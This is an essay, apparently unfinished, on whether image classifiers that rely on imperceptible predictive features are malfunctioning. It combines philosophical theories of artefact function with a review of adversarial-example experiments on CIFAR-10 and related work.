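# Is a classifier malfunctioning when it relies on predictive signals that humans cannot see?

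## What it means for a classifier to malfunction

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today learn the task from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and some of the patterns they rely on are ones people cannot find in the picture. Whether that is a fault in the program depends partly on facts about images and partly on what it means for something people made to have a job and be unfit for it, which philosophers discuss under the name "function".

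An animal shelter might use a classifier to label the photographs people send in as *cat* or *dog*. Given a photograph of a tabby on a sofa, the classifier correctly returns *cat*. Much of the evidence for that label may have come from a faint pattern in the pixel values across the whole picture, rather than from ears or whiskers. The pattern appears more often in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs, but nobody at the shelter could point to it. This is the natural case, in which the classifier uses such signals to label an ordinary, unaltered image correctly. In the perturbed case, someone who knows the program well changes the pixels of the same photograph very slightly, replacing the pattern typical of cats with one typical of dogs. The two photographs look identical to anyone at the shelter, but the classifier now returns *dog*. The altered photograph is an adversarial example,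 an input that somebody has changed by a small amount in order to change the classifier's answer.

### How training produces a classifier

The builders of such a program collect many photographs, and people label each one correctly. The program contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. A formula called the loss measures, as a single number, how much the program's outputs differ from the labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce that number. The builders then test the program on photographs they did not use in training.

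A simplified version of this procedure makes it plain why invisible signals get in. In the model that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out, the label y is +1 for one class (say, cat) and −1 for the other. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one; a measure of how furry the picture is would qualify. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and returns *cat* if the total is positive. The simplest loss is then the average, over the data, of

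−y · (b + Σ w · f(x)).

A feature is predictive if its average product with the label, E[y · f(x)], is above zero, and giving any such feature a positive weight will lower this loss. The loss does not depend on whether a person could see the feature, so, as Ilyas and colleagues put it, a tail or a pair of ears is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

A predictive feature is non-robust if its average agreement with the correct label falls below zero when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each image. The feature then points, on average, to the wrong label. The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε. The definition doesn't mention human vision, but researchers commonly set ε so low that people do not notice the change, so the features that meet the definition are mostly ones people miss. Ilyas and colleagues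 found by experiment that standard image datasets contain such features and that classifiers trained in the usual way use them.

Some adversarial examples may have another origin. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs. They are alterations that change the label without adding or removing any feature of the data, and they work because of a blind spot in one particular set of weights. The perturbed case does not include them. An adversarial bug is much easier to call a fault, since the pattern behind the wrong label predicts nothing. It is harder to say whether the classifier is at fault when the wrong label comes from the same kind of pattern that produces correct labels on other inputs.

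### Function and defect

An item's function is what it is for, as opposed to whatever it happens to do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise that a doctor can hear, but only the pumping is its function. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* lists this distinction first among the things a theory of function has to account for. The second is that a function sets a standard that the item can fail to meet. Something has gone wrong with a heart that does not pump or a laptop fan that does not cool the laptop, but a heart that beats very quietly is not defective for that reason.

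A washing machine with a burnt-out motor is malfunctioning because it has a defect that leaves it unable to wash clothes in the conditions it is meant for. It is still a washing machine, and washing clothes is still its function. An unplugged machine does not wash clothes either, but it does not need repair. User manuals make roughly this distinction. TU Delft's *Why doesn't it work and can it be fixed?* describes a dissertation for which Pozo Arcos studied about 150 manuals for household appliances. The manuals explain what to do about a clogged washing-machine filter but not about a malfunctioning motor.

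"Malfunction" can also name an event, the moment when a thing does not work. In *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, Toyoshima and Jansen distinguish having a malfunction from being malfunctioning. A car whose ignition plug is soaked in fuel has a malfunction all night in the garage, because it would not start if someone tried it, but it is malfunctioning only while someone turns the key. The standing defect matters for the classifier, so "malfunction" is best kept for that. When an item does not achieve its function on a particular occasion, that is a performance failure, whether or not the item is defective.

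### Defects, misses, bad design and misuse

When the shelter's program returns a wrong label, people will say it "doesn't work". At least four different situations can lead to this complaint.

The program may be defective. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) call an item dysfunctional if it is less reliable or less effective than one may justifiably expect of items of its type. Their example is a car's starter motor with a few teeth missing, which usually starts the car but occasionally fails because the gap lines up with the flywheel. The motor is dysfunctional because others of its type do better. A copy of the classifier would be defective in the same way if its weights were scrambled in a download and it mislabeled photographs that every other copy gets right.

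A program may also function properly and still miss, as a sound anti-aircraft missile sometimes does. The missile functions properly if it can hit the kind of target its makers built it for. If they built it for slow aircraft, its inability to catch a modern jet is not a malfunction. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, excludes related failures, such as a car that will not start because it has no petrol, or a computer that does nothing useful because its operator is two years old. On her definition, a failure is a malfunction only if the function is physically possible to perform and a competent operator is trying to get the item to perform it in the conditions for which its makers designed it. Read literally, that definition makes the missile's miss a malfunction, provided the crew was competent and the conditions were right, because Baker is defining an event and Floridi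 and colleagues are describing a capacity. Both definitions depend heavily on what the intended conditions are, and examining a classifier cannot settle whether its intended conditions include photographs that someone has secretly altered.

Philosophers disagree about whether bad design counts as malfunction. Floridi and colleagues imagine a type of ballpoint pen that writes very poorly on most kinds of paper. Each pen works as well as can be expected of its type, so they decline to call it dysfunctional, though they are equally reluctant to say that it functions properly. Baker, by contrast, includes defective design in her list of the sources of malfunction. Her example is the Ford Pinto's petrol tank, which exploded on impact.

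This may be only a dispute about words for pens, but it matters more for classifiers, because ordinary training, carried out correctly, produces reliance on non-robust features. We would expect to find that reliance in every classifier trained in the ordinary way, so the shelter's program appears to work normally when compared with other trained classifiers. But the result depends on the comparison group. Floridi and colleagues accept that an item may belong to several types, and that a whole model of camera can be normal by its own standard yet seem dysfunctional by the standard of cameras in general. The shelter's program could likewise be compared with other trained classifiers or with anything that can tell cats from dogs in a photograph, including the volunteers at the front desk. On the wider comparison, the altered tabby does show that the program performs worse than its peers.

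Finally, the problem may be how the item is used. A telephone that makes a poor doorstop is not a malfunctioning doorstop, because it is not a doorstop. Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts*, gives the example of a clinical thermometer used in an oven. On his analysis, calling something a malfunctioning drill means that its features give a person a reason not to use it for drilling. He adds that the circumstances and the user's abilities must be those that the item's plan of use assumes; a torch with empty batteries gives no light, but nothing is wrong with the torch. Similarly, a vet who runs chest X-rays through the shelter's classifier is at fault when it labels each one *cat* or *dog*, since it has no other labels to return.

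In the natural case, the classifier gives the right label, so there is no performance failure. It could still have a defect hidden by a long run of correct answers, just as the starter motor with missing teeth works on most mornings. In the perturbed case, the label is wrong, but that doesn't show that the classifier is defective, any more than one miss shows that a missile is defective.

### Three accounts of function

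We have so far assumed that we can say what the classifier's job is. Philosophers disagree about what gives an item its function, and their answers lead to different questions about the shelter's program.

According to the design-based account, the intentions, plans or specifications of an artefact's makers or users determine its function. The first zipper had the function of joining two edges of cloth because its inventor meant it to do that, and it would have had that function even if the prototype had jammed. The classifier's function would likewise depend on what its makers meant it to do. They may have wanted correct labels without considering how the program would reach them, or they may have had the stricter requirement that the labels depend on how the animal looks.

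On the etiological account, an item's function is the past effect that explains why selection favoured it and why it is there now. The standard examples are biological. The function of the pancreatic islets, for instance, is to produce certain hormones, because that effect explains their selection. But Artiga also mentions ancient projectile points, which people seem to have kept copying because the points killed animals. Training retains some settings of a classifier's weights and discards others, so the question is which effect it selected those weights for.

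On the goal-contribution account, an item's function is its regular contribution to a goal of some larger system or agent, and the item's history matters little or not at all. The heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to the circulation of the blood. The account grew out of Robert Cummins's work in the 1970s, which defined function as a contribution to any capacity of a larger system, whether or not that system had goals. On the goal-contribution account, a classifier's function depends on whose goal it serves. The shelter wants its photographs in the right folders. Another user of the same program might want to catch people who tamper with photographs, and a label that flips under tampering would matter differently to that user.

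### Why a theory of function should allow for malfunction

Philosophers have long used malfunction to test theories of function, and Floridi and colleagues call it a kind of litmus test. A heart too diseased to pump still has pumping as its function, which is why doctors call it diseased. If an item lost its function when it could no longer perform it, hearts and washing machines that stopped working would no longer be hearts or washing machines. *Malfunction Defended* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2017) quotes Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of the historical view, who takes it as obvious that the members of any functional category can be defective. It also quotes Carolyn Price, who warns against inferring from an item's function that it will tend to perform it. The item may be damaged or in unsuitable surroundings.

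Many philosophers of mind also want to explain what a belief or perception represents by what it is supposed to do. They then need to explain how it can fail to do that, since otherwise nobody could ever be mistaken. This is relevant to classifiers because a label can also be true or false of a picture.

Not everyone accepts the test. Sullivan-Bissett is replying to Paul Davies, who holds that naturalists should give up the notion of malfunction, and she reports that Millikan herself has come to think that true malfunction is rare and that failures usually come from abnormal conditions. Still, the test seems fair to apply to the classifier, provided that it rules out both theories on which nothing could malfunction and theories that count every miss as a malfunction. Either kind of theory would reach a verdict on the shelter's program without examining it.

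### The two questions

Whether the classifier is malfunctioning needs a separate answer for unaltered and altered photographs. One could argue that a classifier that depends on non-robust features is defective all along, and that the altered photograph only reveals the defect. One could equally argue that the classifier is sound in both cases, and that its error on the altered photograph is a performance failure that someone deliberately caused.

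The second question is whether calling either case a malfunction assumes that machines ought to see as people do. This assumption, the human-perception standard, is that a classifier should respond to the properties that humans see and ignore those they do not. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial vulnerability as a "human-centric phenomenon", arguing that a non-robust feature can matter as much as a robust one in ordinary training. But the shelter staff have a reason for saying that *dog* is the wrong label for the altered photograph that does not appeal to human eyesight, which is that the animal on the sofa was a cat. Only their other reason, that the photograph still looks like a photograph of a cat, depends on what humans see.

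## The evidence that invisible signals predict the correct label

The classifier may have called the altered tabby a dog because it followed a pattern that usually leads to the right label. The main evidence on whether photographs contain such patterns comes from experiments that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019 and from the argument that followed.

### Usefulness with and without an adversary

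Ilyas and colleagues measure a feature's usefulness by its average product with the label, E[y · f(x)]. A feature that always equals the label scores 1, and one unrelated to the label scores 0. They call a feature ρ-useful if its score is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero.

Robust usefulness is the same average after an adversary has done its worst:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ],

where the minimum runs over every change δ that the perturbation budget permits. The adversary knows the correct label and chooses a separate δ for each picture. If the result is at least γ, for some γ above zero, the feature is γ-robustly useful. The dividing line between robust and non-robust features is a generous one, since a feature that drops from 0.9 to 0.1 under attack still counts as robust.

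We also need to define the size of a change. One common rule is that no single input value may change by more than ε. Another is that the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.5 under the second rule, the largest allowed change, spread evenly, moves each number by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 brightness steps on a screen.

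### One visible signal and ten thousand invisible ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a small model that helps explain how a signal too faint to see could be useful to a classifier. The version here uses slightly weaker signals than the original, so that the visible signal still adds useful information.

As before, y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the two are equally likely. One strong signal, which we can think of as ear shape, is either +1 or −1 and matches y 95% of the time. There are also ten thousand weak signals, each with a mean of 0.02y and a variance of 1. Each weak signal is almost entirely noise, and its sign matches y just 50.8% of the time.

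If the noise in each of the ten thousand weak signals is independent of the noise in the others, their average predicts the label more accurately than the ears do. The average still has a mean of 0.02y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the mean is two standard deviations from zero on the correct side. If the average is normally distributed, it has the correct sign with probability Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

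The best classifier adds the log odds from the strong signal to those from the weak signals. The strong signal contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in favour of the label it indicates. If the average of the weak signals is z standard deviations above zero, it contributes 4z in favour of *cat*. If the animal is a cat, z is normally distributed around 2.

- When the ears point to *cat*, the classifier is right if 4z + 2.94 is positive, which means z above −0.74. That has probability Φ(2.74) = 99.7%.
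- When the ears point to *dog*, it is right if 4z − 2.94 is positive, which means z above 0.74. That has probability Φ(1.26) = 89.7%.

Overall the classifier is right with probability 0.95 × 0.997 + 0.05 × 0.897, or about 99.2%. By symmetry, the figure is the same for dogs.

An adversary who can shift each input by up to 0.04 will move every weak signal by 0.04 towards the wrong label, which changes its mean from 0.02y to −0.02y. The average of the weak signals is then centred two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so a classifier that uses only the weak signals is right Φ(−2) = 2.3% of the time. The best combination of the ears and the weak signals is right 0.95 × Φ(−1.26) + 0.05 × Φ(−2.74) = 0.95 × 0.103 + 0.05 × 0.003, or about 9.8% of the time. A shift of 0.04 cannot change the sign of a signal whose value is +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only the ears is still right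 95% of the time.

| What the classifier uses | Ordinary inputs | Attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signals only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best combination | 99.2% | 9.8% |
| Strong signal only | 95% | 95% |

Each weak signal has a usefulness of 0.02, which the attack changes to −0.02. The average of all the weak signals, rescaled to a variance of one, has a usefulness of 0.89, which the attack changes to −0.89. This average is therefore a useful, non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define it, and it is nearly as useful as the ears, which score 0.90.

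Tsipras and colleagues proved that, when the strong signal is this reliable, any classifier that gets a fraction d of ordinary inputs wrong can get at most a fraction 19d of attacked inputs right. A classifier with 99.2% accuracy on ordinary inputs can therefore have at most about 15% accuracy under attack. More training data would not raise this limit, because the combination above is already the best possible rule for ordinary inputs. The builders have to choose between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack.

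The model's inventors built this trade-off into it, and real photographs might contain no such signals, or the noise in their pixels might be too correlated for averaging to help. As a first check, Tsipras and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while training against an adversary gave them none.

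### Training with fewer non-robust features

Nobody has a list of the non-robust features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues could not delete them directly. They instead used one classifier to filter the training data for another.

The researchers began with adversarial training. For each photograph, the algorithm finds the permitted change that raises the loss the most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed photograph. Relying on a feature that these changes can reverse now raises the loss, so the resulting "hardened" classifier mostly does not use such features.

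They then rebuilt the training set. To replace a photograph of a cat, they took another training photograph at random, perhaps of a lorry. They adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until the hardened classifier's last internal layer, the list of numbers from which it computes the label, was nearly the same as it had been for the cat. They labelled the new picture *cat*. Because they had picked the lorry at random, whatever remained of it had no systematic relation to the label. They trained a new classifier on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on ordinary photographs. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary classifier in place of the hardened one.

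| How they trained the classifier (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary photographs | Attacked, ε = 0.25 | Attacked, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with the hardened classifier | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with an ordinary classifier | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

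Two classifiers trained in the same ordinary way, but on different sets of pictures, correctly labeled 4.5% and 48.2% of mildly attacked photographs. Only the training pictures differed, so the weakness to these attacks comes at least partly from the data and not just from the training algorithm.

The pictures rebuilt with the hardened classifier probably still contain some non-robust features, though fewer than the original photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the construction and tested the resulting classifiers with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks, under the rule that limits the change to each pixel separately. They found only limited robustness and doubt that anyone has extracted truly robust features from real photographs. The comparison between 4.5% and 48.2% still holds despite this objection.

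The experiment shows that filtering the pictures makes a classifier less vulnerable, but what the filter removed may not have helped predict the labels.

### Training on photographs with the wrong labels

To fill the gap, Ilyas and colleagues tried to make non-robust features the only useful thing in the training set. They proceeded as follows.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier, the source classifier, on correctly labelled photographs.
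2. They chose a target label for each training photograph. In one version, the random-label set, they picked the target at random. In the other, the shifted-label set, they always picked the next class on the list, so that every cat received the same wrong label.
3. They altered each photograph, within a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, until the source classifier returned the target label.
4. They stored the altered photograph with the target label. To a person, the photographs looked unchanged and the labels looked wrong.
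5. They trained a new classifier on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the new classifier scored 63.3% after training on the random-label set and 43.7% after training on the shifted-label set, compared with 95.3% after training on the original photographs. On a set of larger photographs in nine broad animal classes, the corresponding figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%. If the alterations had been meaningless noise that happened to fool the source classifier, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful.

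Although lower, the 43.7% result is stronger evidence. In the random-label set, a picture's visible content is nearly unrelated to its label, though an alteration may add a little visible evidence for the target. In the shifted-label set, the visible content is consistently paired with the wrong label, so a classifier that learned from it would give every ordinary cat the next label on the list. The new classifier gave only 16.2% of the test photographs the label after the correct one.

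The two-signal example shows how this can happen. Suppose an adversary shifts all the weak signals by 0.04 towards the wrong label, and someone then records that label as correct. The weak signals now agree with the recorded label as well as they originally agreed with the true one, but the ears disagree with it 95% of the time. The best rule for these data therefore counts the ears in reverse, treating cat's ears as a sign of a dog. A classifier that learns this rule still labels about 90.2% of ordinary inputs correctly (0.95 × 0.897 + 0.05 × 0.997).

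Ilyas and colleagues also ran the procedure with a hardened classifier as the source. Its mistakes should depend much less on non-robust features, so the alterations should contain little to learn from. A new classifier trained on the resulting shifted-label set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, which is what we would expect if it had learned from the visible content. In a separate check, they used a newly collected test set in case the original test photographs were unusual. The classifier trained on the shifted-label set scored 44% on it, and the one trained on the random-label set scored 55%.

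These results are at least as relevant to unaltered images as to perturbed ones, because the new classifier correctly labelled many unaltered test photographs using patterns that nobody could see in its training pictures. We can't infer from them how much of an ordinary classifier's accuracy comes from such patterns, because an ordinary classifier can also use the visible content.

### Alterations with nothing to learn from

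The online journal *Distill* published comments on the experiments, with replies. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that an attacker can also fool a classifier with alterations that don't help a new classifier, trained on the altered photographs, to label ordinary ones.

An ordinary attack changes the picture in whatever direction most quickly raises the target label's score. If aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, an attack meant to make a classifier label a dog as an aeroplane may make the picture a little bluer, and blueness does predict aeroplanes. To avoid adding such predictive signals, Nakkiran trained ten more classifiers of the same design and searched for alterations that made the target classifier return the wrong label while the other ten still returned the right one.

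These alterations fooled the target classifier 98.6% of the time when the change to each pixel was limited separately, but they hardly ever transferred to other classifiers. A newly trained classifier gave the attacker's label in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with these alterations, the new classifier scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones. It had learned from the visible content because the alterations contained nothing it could learn from.

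Nakkiran also built an example whose data have no fragile signal. The task is to tell black squares from white ones. Each pixel has a little noise, and 10% of the training examples have the wrong label. A simple rule based on overall brightness solves the task and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a neural network on 10,000 squares until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then made it mislabel almost every test square. When he stopped training early, the network was robust. The fault came from fitting the wrong labels, not from learning a useful pattern in the squares.

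Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result. They replied that they had claimed that adversarial examples "will not just go away as we fix bugs in our models", not that all of them come from useful features. They also saw some support for their account in the fact that Nakkiran's alterations did not transfer between classifiers, since different classifiers should share a weakness if they have learned the same features from the same data.

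Part of the exchange favours Nakkiran, however. When he repeated the original shifted-label experiment with an ordinary attack and the per-pixel limit, the new classifier scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. The first score is well above chance, so the invisible patterns still helped, but the visible content had more influence. With the sum-of-squares limit and a larger budget than Ilyas and colleagues had used, the scores were 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones, so the invisible patterns had slightly more influence. The amount of predictive signal used evidently varies from one attack to another.

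### Whether the definition picks out the right thing

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, asked what a non-robust feature might look like. He considered only linear features, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. For these, robust usefulness has a simple form:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · (sensitivity / spread).

Sensitivity is how far an attacker can move the unscaled feature per unit of budget. Spread is how much the feature varies between ordinary pictures. A feature is fragile if a small push can move it far relative to its normal variation. In the two-signal example, the average of the weak signals has a sensitivity of 1 and a spread of only 0.022. The loss is 0.04/0.022, or about 1.8. This is twice the feature's usefulness, so the usefulness changes sign.

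Goh broke photographs of lorries and frogs down into their main patterns of variation and applied the formula to each one. The fine-grained patterns were fragile but not very useful. No single pattern stood out as both fragile and useful, but he could construct a feature with both properties by adding many weak patterns together, as in the two-signal example.

But he could also construct a useful, non-robust feature by mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Suppose a feature is the sum of a measurement of the animal's ear shape and the brightness of one corner pixel, which barely varies between photographs and is unrelated to the animal. The sum predicts the label because it includes ear shape, but an attacker can reverse that prediction by changing the pixel. The sum meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though it contains no invisible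 signal that predicts the label.

So a classifier could meet the definition without being evidence that invisible signals predict the correct label. The shifted-label experiment rules this out, as Goh had noticed and Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in their reply. An attack on the mixed feature would change the corner pixel and leave the ears alone. The new classifier would then learn to pair cat's ears with the wrong label and do badly on ordinary photographs, but it got 43.7% of them right.

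Nakkiran objects to the definition more radically. He argues that for any robust feature, one can write down another function that gives the same value on every real picture but changes wildly when anyone alters a pixel. If any function counts as a feature, every set of pictures has non-robust features, and we learn nothing about the pictures by saying so. Ilyas and colleagues conceded to Goh that the definition still needed to be more precise. The case for invisible predictive signals therefore depends more on the mislabelled photographs than on the definition.

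### Learning from another classifier's mistakes

Eric Wallace, another commentator in *Distill*, interpreted the experiment with mislabelled photographs differently, as a case of distillation, the practice of training one classifier to imitate another. The source classifier learned from correct labels, and the wrong labels in the new training set are its outputs for the altered photographs. Those labels could therefore pass on some of what the source classifier learned about real cats and dogs. This would make it less surprising that a classifier trained on wrong labels can classify real photographs correctly.

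Ilyas and colleagues agreed that the experiment is a kind of distillation. But they replied that the source classifier could have passed on only its non-robust features, because the shifted-label set paired the visible content of each image with the wrong label.

The reply seems adequate for the question of malfunction. Wallace's reading does mean we can't conclude from the experiment that the new classifier would have found the invisible patterns without help from a classifier that had already learned them. But the source classifier acquired its sensitivities without such help, from ordinary photographs with correct labels, and a new classifier that took over some of them could label other ordinary photographs correctly. That is hard to explain if the sensitivities had no connection with the correct labels.

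### Whether the signals help under other methods of training

Li and colleagues argue that a feature can help with one method of training and still not be "truly useful". They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a mark that someone adds to certain training pictures so that a classifier will link it to a label. The mark predicts the label in those pictures but has nothing to do with the objects in them.

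Li and colleagues trained networks on pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that learn without labels. The first of these three trains a network to recognise two edited copies of a picture as the same picture, the second trains it to fill in hidden patches, and the third trains it to remove added noise. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on top of what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches with the original photographs. They scored each kind of feature by its lowest result across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Adversarial examples made for a network trained by one method rarely fooled networks trained by another.

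This is good evidence that the invisible patterns have fewer uses than edges, colours and shapes, but weaker evidence that they aren't real. A pattern can predict the label without helping with other tasks, just as a hallmark shows where a silver spoon was tested but wouldn't help anyone reconstruct the spoon's missing half. Li and colleagues also took their non-robust features from a classifier trained with labels. They therefore tested whether other methods can use that classifier's signals, not whether those methods find fragile signals of their own.

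The patterns in the shifted-label experiment differ from a backdoor in one way, which is that they helped with ordinary, unaltered photographs. Someone has to add a backdoor to the pictures, and it predicts nothing in photographs that lack it. Helping with ordinary photographs is the kind of usefulness that matters for a program like the shelter's, which learns from labels and only has to return labels.

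### Features that share neurons

More recent work looks for the cause of adversarial errors in how a network stores its features. A layer of a neural network holds a list of numbers, one for each neuron. We can picture a feature as a direction in the space of these numbers, and the network reads off how strongly the feature is present by measuring how far the current state lies along that direction. If there are more features than neurons, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so each reading picks up a little of other features as well. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. For a feature j with strength a_j and direction v_j, the reading is

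a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j),

where the sum runs over all the other features and v_i · v_j measures the overlap between two directions.

The sum is usually small because few features are present in any one picture, but an attacker can make it large by raising many features slightly. Suppose that a hundred other features each overlap with the direction for *dog* by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the reading for *dog*, but raising all of them by 0.1 adds 1. Many tiny changes add up, as in the two-signal example, but here the features need not have anything to do with dogs.

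Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that were given 100 features to store in 20 neurons. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them. Networks that stored more features were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples, although vulnerability dipped where features formed opposed pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features a network stored.

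Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so they relied on indirect signs. For hardened and ordinary versions of ResNet18, a standard design, they trained a second network to describe each layer's state with a small number of active features. The description was more accurate for the more strongly hardened versions, which they take as a sign that those versions have less superposition. A strong attack also multiplied the number of active features in the last stage of the ordinary network by about 2.8. These findings fit the theory, but Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that other causes may also contribute.

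Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, devised a task in which they could calculate the right answer after any change to the input. Each input contained a certain amount of evidence for each class, and the right answer was the class with the most. When the network had as many internal dimensions as there were classes, a thousand attempted attacks produced no adversarial example, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer. When it had fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and they closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features (a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

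In this task, superposition was enough to create the weakness, but Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is always the cause. They also trained vision transformers, a common modern type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. When they forced a transformer to represent the ten classes with only two numbers, the overlaps between classes had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's side effects on the other classes. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks could still succeed.

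Ilyas and colleagues treat the transfer of adversarial examples between classifiers as a sign that the classifiers share predictive features. Stevinson and colleagues found that transfer rose from 5% to 98% as they strengthened the correlations in the training data, which led separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way. Two classifiers may therefore make the same mistake because of how they arrange their features. Transfer alone does not show that an alteration contains a signal that predicts the wrong label in ordinary photographs.

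The shifted-label experiment does not depend on transfer in this way, because the new classifier had to classify ordinary photographs correctly. Gorton and Lewis also propose an explanation for this experiment. They suggest that the alterations contain overlapping combinations of features that are "genuinely useful" to the network, though they did not test this separately. If they are right, the invisible patterns may be fragments of many familiar features rather than a separate class of hidden ones, but they would still help to predict the label.

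### How vulnerable classifiers remain

None of this work has eliminated adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis write that essentially all neural networks have them and that no explanation is generally accepted. Stevinson and colleagues write in a 2026 conference paper that attackers can still generate them reliably. Their attacks on vision transformers changed each colour value by no more than two steps out of 255.

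Adversarial training remains the dominant defence, but in the 2019 experiments it cut accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 95.3% to 90.8%. The resulting classifier still mislabelled 29% of the photographs under the stronger attack. Gorton and Lewis think some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable if superposition is the main cause of the vulnerability, since a network that stopped packing its features together could store fewer of them. Both superposition papers study fairly small research models. They show that the vulnerability persists in common designs, but they do not measure how often an attacker would succeed against the largest commercial vision systems.

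The evidence supports only the claim that some adversarial errors exploit signals that predict the correct label in ordinary photographs, while others do not. Nobody could tell which kind of error the shelter's program made on the altered tabby by looking at the photograph, or even by checking whether other classifiers also call it a dog. A better test would be to alter many photographs by the same method, train a new classifier on them with the labels that the attack produced, and see whether it can tell cats from dogs in unaltered photographs.

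## Function as what the makers and users intended

Suppose the shelter runs that test and finds that the alteration to the tabby was of the predictive kind. The staff then know why the program returned *dog*, but to decide whether it malfunctioned, they still have to say what it is for. On the design-based account, its purpose depends on what its makers or users intended. If two shelters bought identical copies of one classifier, the first to save volunteers some filing and the second to guard against doctored photographs, the same wrong label might be a malfunction only at the second.

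Baker would accept this. She argues that no arrangement of particles is a malfunction apart from people's concepts and interests, but that when someone picks up a telephone and hears no dial tone, the malfunction is as real as the telephone. On her view, whether the program malfunctioned is a question of fact, and the answer depends partly on what certain people intended.

### Baker's definition of malfunction

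*The threat of thinking things into existence* (2020) summarises Baker's account, on which an artefact's proper function is the use that its designers or producers intended for it. Baker's first attempt at a definition of malfunction builds on this account. It counts a failure to perform the proper function as a malfunction if and only if the function is physically possible and a competent operator is trying to use the artefact for it in the intended conditions.

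A car's brakes fail to perform their function if the driver presses the pedal and the car does not slow down. An artifact can fail because its makers chose the wrong material, as with a key cut from soft metal, or because the material itself is faulty, as with mortar that contains too much sand. It can also fail because of its design or later damage. Nothing has damaged the shelter's classifier since its training, so if its reliance on non-robust features is a defect, the defect must come from the design or from the training photographs, which are the nearest thing a classifier has to materials.

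Baker counts a failure as a malfunction only if the function is possible to perform, a condition she includes because of perpetual motion machines and amulets. She says an amulet does have the function of protecting its owner, but its failure to do so is not a malfunction, because no amulet could protect anyone. Some classifiers resemble amulets in this respect. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists the ways AI products fail, based on 283 reported cases. Its "impossible tasks" category includes programs that are claimed to detect criminality from a person's appearance. Labelling the altered tabby, however, is possible. Any volunteer can do it, and the hardened classifier labelled most attacked photographs correctly.

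Makers can still intend something that no program could do. In the two-signal example, a classifier that gets 99% of ordinary inputs right can get at most 19% of attacked inputs right. If its makers intended 99% on both, the shortfall would not be a malfunction on Baker's definition.

Read literally, Baker's requirement of a competent operator makes a malfunction depend on what the operator is trying to do. Suppose a volunteer uploads the altered tabby in good faith to get a correct label, while the person who altered it runs the same program at home to check that it now returns *dog*. The program does exactly the same thing both times, but the definition allows a malfunction only in the volunteer's case. This inconsistency disappears if we ask about the standing defect instead of the event, since the program has the defect on both occasions or on neither.

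Most of the disagreement about the altered tabby is about the conditions in which the classifier is meant to work. Toyoshima and Jansen point out that no car has the function of driving while chained to a block of concrete. A car that stays put under those conditions needs no repair. An altered photograph might be like the concrete, or it might be like a steep hill, which is difficult but which the car should manage. Which one it resembles depends on the conditions the makers intended the classifier to handle.

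### Use plans and justified beliefs

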